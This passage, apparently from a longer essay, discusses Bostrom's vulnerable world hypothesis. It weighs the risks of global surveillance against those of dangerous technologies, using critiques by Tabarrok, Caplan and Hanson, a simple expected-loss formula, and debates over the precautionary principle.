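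A commenter in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* made a similar point by imagining an "urn of literature". Most books in it are harmless, some move people to do good or bad things, and perhaps one magical combination of words would drive readers to mass suicide or murder. The commenter considered this absurd, and thought the urn of inventions absurd for the same reason. The comparison is unfair to the hypothesis, because people have built weapons that can destroy cities, whereas no novel has come close to causing such harm. But it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of a black ball justifies restrictions, because that person would also have to support censoring novels.

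Bostrom relies on more than the bare possibility of a dangerous technology. He describes classes of danger and explains how surveillance would deal with some of them. If a few thousand people would use an easily made weapon, the police have to catch them beforehand, whatever the weapon is. This argument can justify surveillance only if the surveillance state doesn't create more danger than it removes.

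### Could the remedy be worse than the danger?

Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would increase the total risk of catastrophe, even setting aside the harm to freedom and happiness. Such a state would have to stay in power to carry out its task, he reasons, so it would crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures and block any invention that might strengthen its rivals, including antidotes. He compares this with feudal Europe, where landowners kept their position until merchants and industrialists grew rich enough to demand a share of power.

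He also expects the state to look for dangerous technologies. Bostrom suggests that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons in case someone tried to break away, and the Panopticon needs powerful AI. Even a government founded with good intentions could be taken over by a narrow group. Existing governments subsidise farming and fossil fuels despite the damage, and Tabarrok blames their incentives rather than a lack of power, so giving a government more power wouldn't correct this.

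He argues from history that states have come closest to devastating civilization. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's, and the Soviet Union and Communist China together probably killed more than 100 million people. None of these reaches Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. They show that governments can kill on an enormous scale, but not that governments would remain the greater danger after a black ball, because no individual in those periods could have killed millions alone.

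On the website Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for it. In the book chapter he was discussing, he raised the figure to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if it does not fall.

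In an earlier extract from the chapter, on Econlib (2005), he argues that rival countries help bring totalitarian regimes to an end. Hitler's planned thousand-year empire lasted less than 13 years because other states defeated it. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping allowed people in China to return to fairly normal lives. A totalitarian regime needs each new generation of leaders to believe in it, which is difficult if they can see people living better elsewhere. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it or foreign example to discredit it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a world government's policies by moving to another country.

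Caplan admits that his figures are guesses, and they have no better statistical basis than a guess about black balls. They are still useful because they quantify the danger of the remedy as well as the danger it is meant to prevent.

In his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson criticises Bostrom for leaving this comparison incomplete. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of stronger governance because they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks into the far future for new benefits of governance should look just as hard for new drawbacks. Lawyers say that laws built on extreme cases turn out badly, and Hanson fears the same of policies. There are unlikely but terrible scenarios on both sides, he argues, and weighing them may be very hard.

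Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of theoretical lethality and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, nuclear weapons were about level with the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. One reader objected that the price of building a bomb doesn't matter to a thief who steals one. The missing trend is a reason to expect less danger in the near future, but a sudden discovery might break any trend.

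The commenters who thought Tabarrok had misread Bostrom objected to how he used Bostrom's statement that it is unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance. In context, the statement is about an imagined pathogen that could kill billions in a single malicious release. Another reply was that Tabarrok's alternatives, such as better vaccines, don't contradict Bostrom, because a pathogen that vaccines could stop by default would not be a black ball.

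Tabarrok answered by citing the policy summary at the head of Bostrom's paper, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Someone could accept this claim about what complete protection would require and still decide that such protection is too dangerous to have. Tabarrok is right, however, that the paper describes the benefits of surveillance in far more detail than its dangers. When a commenter suggested that extra surveillance could be temporary, Tabarrok replied that this would require a reliable way to take the powers back.

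### Weighing a measure that adds its own risk

A simple formula can express the disagreement. Let p be the probability of devastation without a proposed measure, r the share of that risk the measure would remove, q the probability of devastation the measure would add, and L the loss from devastation. Let C be the measure's ordinary drawbacks, such as expense and lost privacy.

Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L + qL, plus the cost C. The measure is therefore worthwhile if

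(p·r − q)L > C

Suppose p is 10 per cent. If half of that risk comes from Type-1 dangers, and surveillance would prevent 60 per cent of those but nothing else, r is 0.3. Surveillance then removes 3 percentage points of risk. Before costs, the net gain is 1 per cent of L if surveillance also adds 2 points of risk, and the net loss is 1 per cent of L if it adds 4. With L at 1.2 billion deaths, surveillance would save an expected 12 million lives in the first case and lose as many in the second.

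A larger possible disaster doesn't by itself justify a policy. Making L a thousand times larger multiplies both the gain from a measure that reduces overall risk and the loss from one that increases it by a thousand, so the better choice stays the same. A large enough L can make the ordinary cost C negligible, but it can't justify a measure that adds more risk than it removes. This limits which policies the urn argument can support, provided people count the dangers of the remedy as seriously as those of the black ball.

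As Bostrom says, the reason in favour of surveillance is "roughly proportional" to the probability of the danger, but the overall case for it is not. If p falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the risk removed halves from 3 points to 1.5, while the risk added stays at 2 points. A net gain of 1 per cent of L therefore becomes a net loss of 0.5 per cent. The overall case disappears when p falls below q/r, which here is 6.7 per cent.

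Going by Caplan's figures, q might be about 25 percentage points, the difference between his probability of lasting totalitarianism under a single world government and his probability if the number of countries does not fall. If lasting totalitarianism is as bad as devastation, someone who puts p at 10 per cent over the same period should reject world government even if it would remove the risk of devastation entirely. Someone who puts p at 60 per cent and r at one half should accept it, since it would remove 30 points of risk and add 25. Anyone who thinks a thousand years of totalitarianism is three times as bad as devastation should multiply q by three.

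The same method can be used to compare building the surveillance system now with waiting. Suppose a government builds it only when a black ball appears, and the chance that it gets enough warning is w. It then accepts the system's own risk only when it needs the system, so the gain is p·w·(r − q)L. With q at 2 per cent, this is 2.8 per cent of L multiplied by w, compared with 1 per cent of L for building now, so waiting is better if w is above about 36 per cent. If a system built in a hurry would be more dangerous, with q at 10 per cent, w would have to be above 50 per cent. Bostrom's examples of sudden discoveries give some reason to think w is low, but no one has a way of measuring it.

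### The same dispute over precaution

Environmental lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem with the precautionary principle, which has appeared in international treaties since the 1980s. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) summarises the principle's many versions as the idea that people should act to prevent a catastrophe for health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established that an activity would cause it.

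The philosopher Neil Manson broke such principles into three parts: how bad the damage would be, how much evidence of it is required, and what people should do about it. In the most extreme version, the damage is catastrophic, a mere possibility is enough evidence, and the remedy is a ban. Manson showed that this version defeats itself. For example, a ban on vaccine research might prevent the accidental release of a new virus, but it might also leave the world defenceless against a natural one. Because both catastrophes are possible, the principle forbids both the research and the ban. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since many different gods are possible.

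The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a more practical version of the objection, arguing that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because most decisions carry risks on every side. If regulators demand years of extra tests for a medicine, they protect patients from side effects but leave others untreated. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest. Advocates of surveillance make this mistake if they think only about black balls, as do opponents who think only about tyranny.

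The philosopher Martin Peterson went further and argued in 2006 that the principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. In his version, people must always prefer the action less likely to have a fatal result. He proved that this conflicts with other plausible requirements of rational choice, including one that allows other changes to balance a small enough change in the risk of disaster. Boyer-Kassem disputes several of Peterson's premises. He objects, among other things, that some losses may not be comparable with ordinary gains, in which case nobody has to accept that the two can be balanced.

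Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and their co-authors proposed a narrower principle in 2014. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, and reserve precaution for "ruin", meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be undone. Anyone who wanted to take an action that risked ruin would have to show with near-certainty that it was safe, because small chances of ruin add up if people keep taking them. They treated nuclear power on a limited scale as an ordinary risk, but genetically modified crops as a possible source of ruin.

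In *Risky Business*, Read and Burnham defend the principle against the charge that it is a blunt instrument. They discuss a decision by the Supreme Court of the Philippines that relied on the principle to stop work on a genetically modified crop. Some scientists in the Philippines and the United States called the decision anti-science, and the court reversed it in 2016. Many biologists doubt that such crops can spread harm in a way that conventionally bred ones can't. The narrower principle therefore doesn't end the argument, but it focuses it on whether the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

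Someone who applied the narrower principle to the urn would also have to apply it to the remedies. A global surveillance state would affect everyone and might be impossible to remove, so its supporters would have to show with near-certainty that it was safe, as the principle requires of people who release a new organism.

### Which limits would help?

One possible limit is to act only on dangers whose mechanism someone can describe. This would allow restrictions on mirror bacteria and rule out a ban on poetry. It would also prevent most misuse of the urn argument, since a politician would have to explain how a feared technology causes harm and how the proposed measure would stop it. But the rule gives no protection against a danger that nobody has described. In the "easy nukes" story, it would have allowed no precautions until Szilard had his idea, when it would have been too late for most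 of them.

Another limit is to prefer reversible measures. *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a critique of proposals to make governments care more about the distant future, cites the population-control programmes that fears of overpopulation inspired in India and China. In 1976 alone, Indian officials sterilised more than six million men, many of them under pressure. The mass famines policymakers had feared did not happen, but most of the men could not undo the operation. A temporary tax or a pause in research would have been easier to correct.

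Reversibility lowers q. If permanent surveillance would add 4 points of risk, but a future government had a 75 per cent chance of dismantling it before it did harm, the added risk would fall to 1 point. In the earlier example, this would turn a net loss of 1 per cent of L into a net gain of 2 per cent. But dismantling it would require the people who hold the power to give it up. Bostrom himself quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that an architecture of surveillance would be hard to dismantle once it existed.

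Governments can also choose measures that are useful even if the urn holds no black balls. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), which Bostrom directed, recommended international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, because most existing plans dealt with modest outbreaks within one country. These exercises would also help in a severe natural pandemic, and if that benefit covers their cost, people can support them without agreeing on the value of p. Air filters and faster detection of outbreaks have the same advantage. Choosing measures this way favours defences against familiar kinds of disaster, though, because a defence against something entirely new may have no everyday use.

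Finally, governments could try targeted measures before general ones, which Bostrom says may be prudent. His suggestions include tracking important biological equipment, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, making suppliers verify their customers and protecting whistleblowers. Such measures can also backfire, for example by delaying work on a vaccine or drawing attention to a dangerous method. The table compares them with general surveillance, using invented figures for the laboratory checks.

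| Measure | r | q | Net gain at p = 10% | Net gain at p = 5% | Lowest p at which it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General surveillance, lower added risk | 0.3 | 2% | +1% of L | −0.5% of L | 6.7% |
| General surveillance, higher added risk | 0.3 | 4% | −1% of L | −2.5% of L | 13.3% |
| Checks in risky laboratories | 0.03 | 0.1% | +0.2% of L | +0.05% of L | 3.3% |

With these figures, the checks remove only a tenth as much risk as general surveillance, but they add so little risk that they reduce the total in both columns. A government unsure of p and q is more likely to do some good with the checks than with general surveillance, and less likely to do great harm.

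Tabarrok and Bostrom are close to agreement here. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies, such as the monitoring of nuclear weapons, could reduce risk. Bostrom had already argued that such measures cover only some scenarios and may protect people only for a time. Background checks in biology laboratories, for example, would not stop a black ball from another field. For most of his life, Nielsen thought society should pursue science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. The vulnerable world hypothesis has made him doubt that this approach can last for ever, but he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society, and he has not yet found one.
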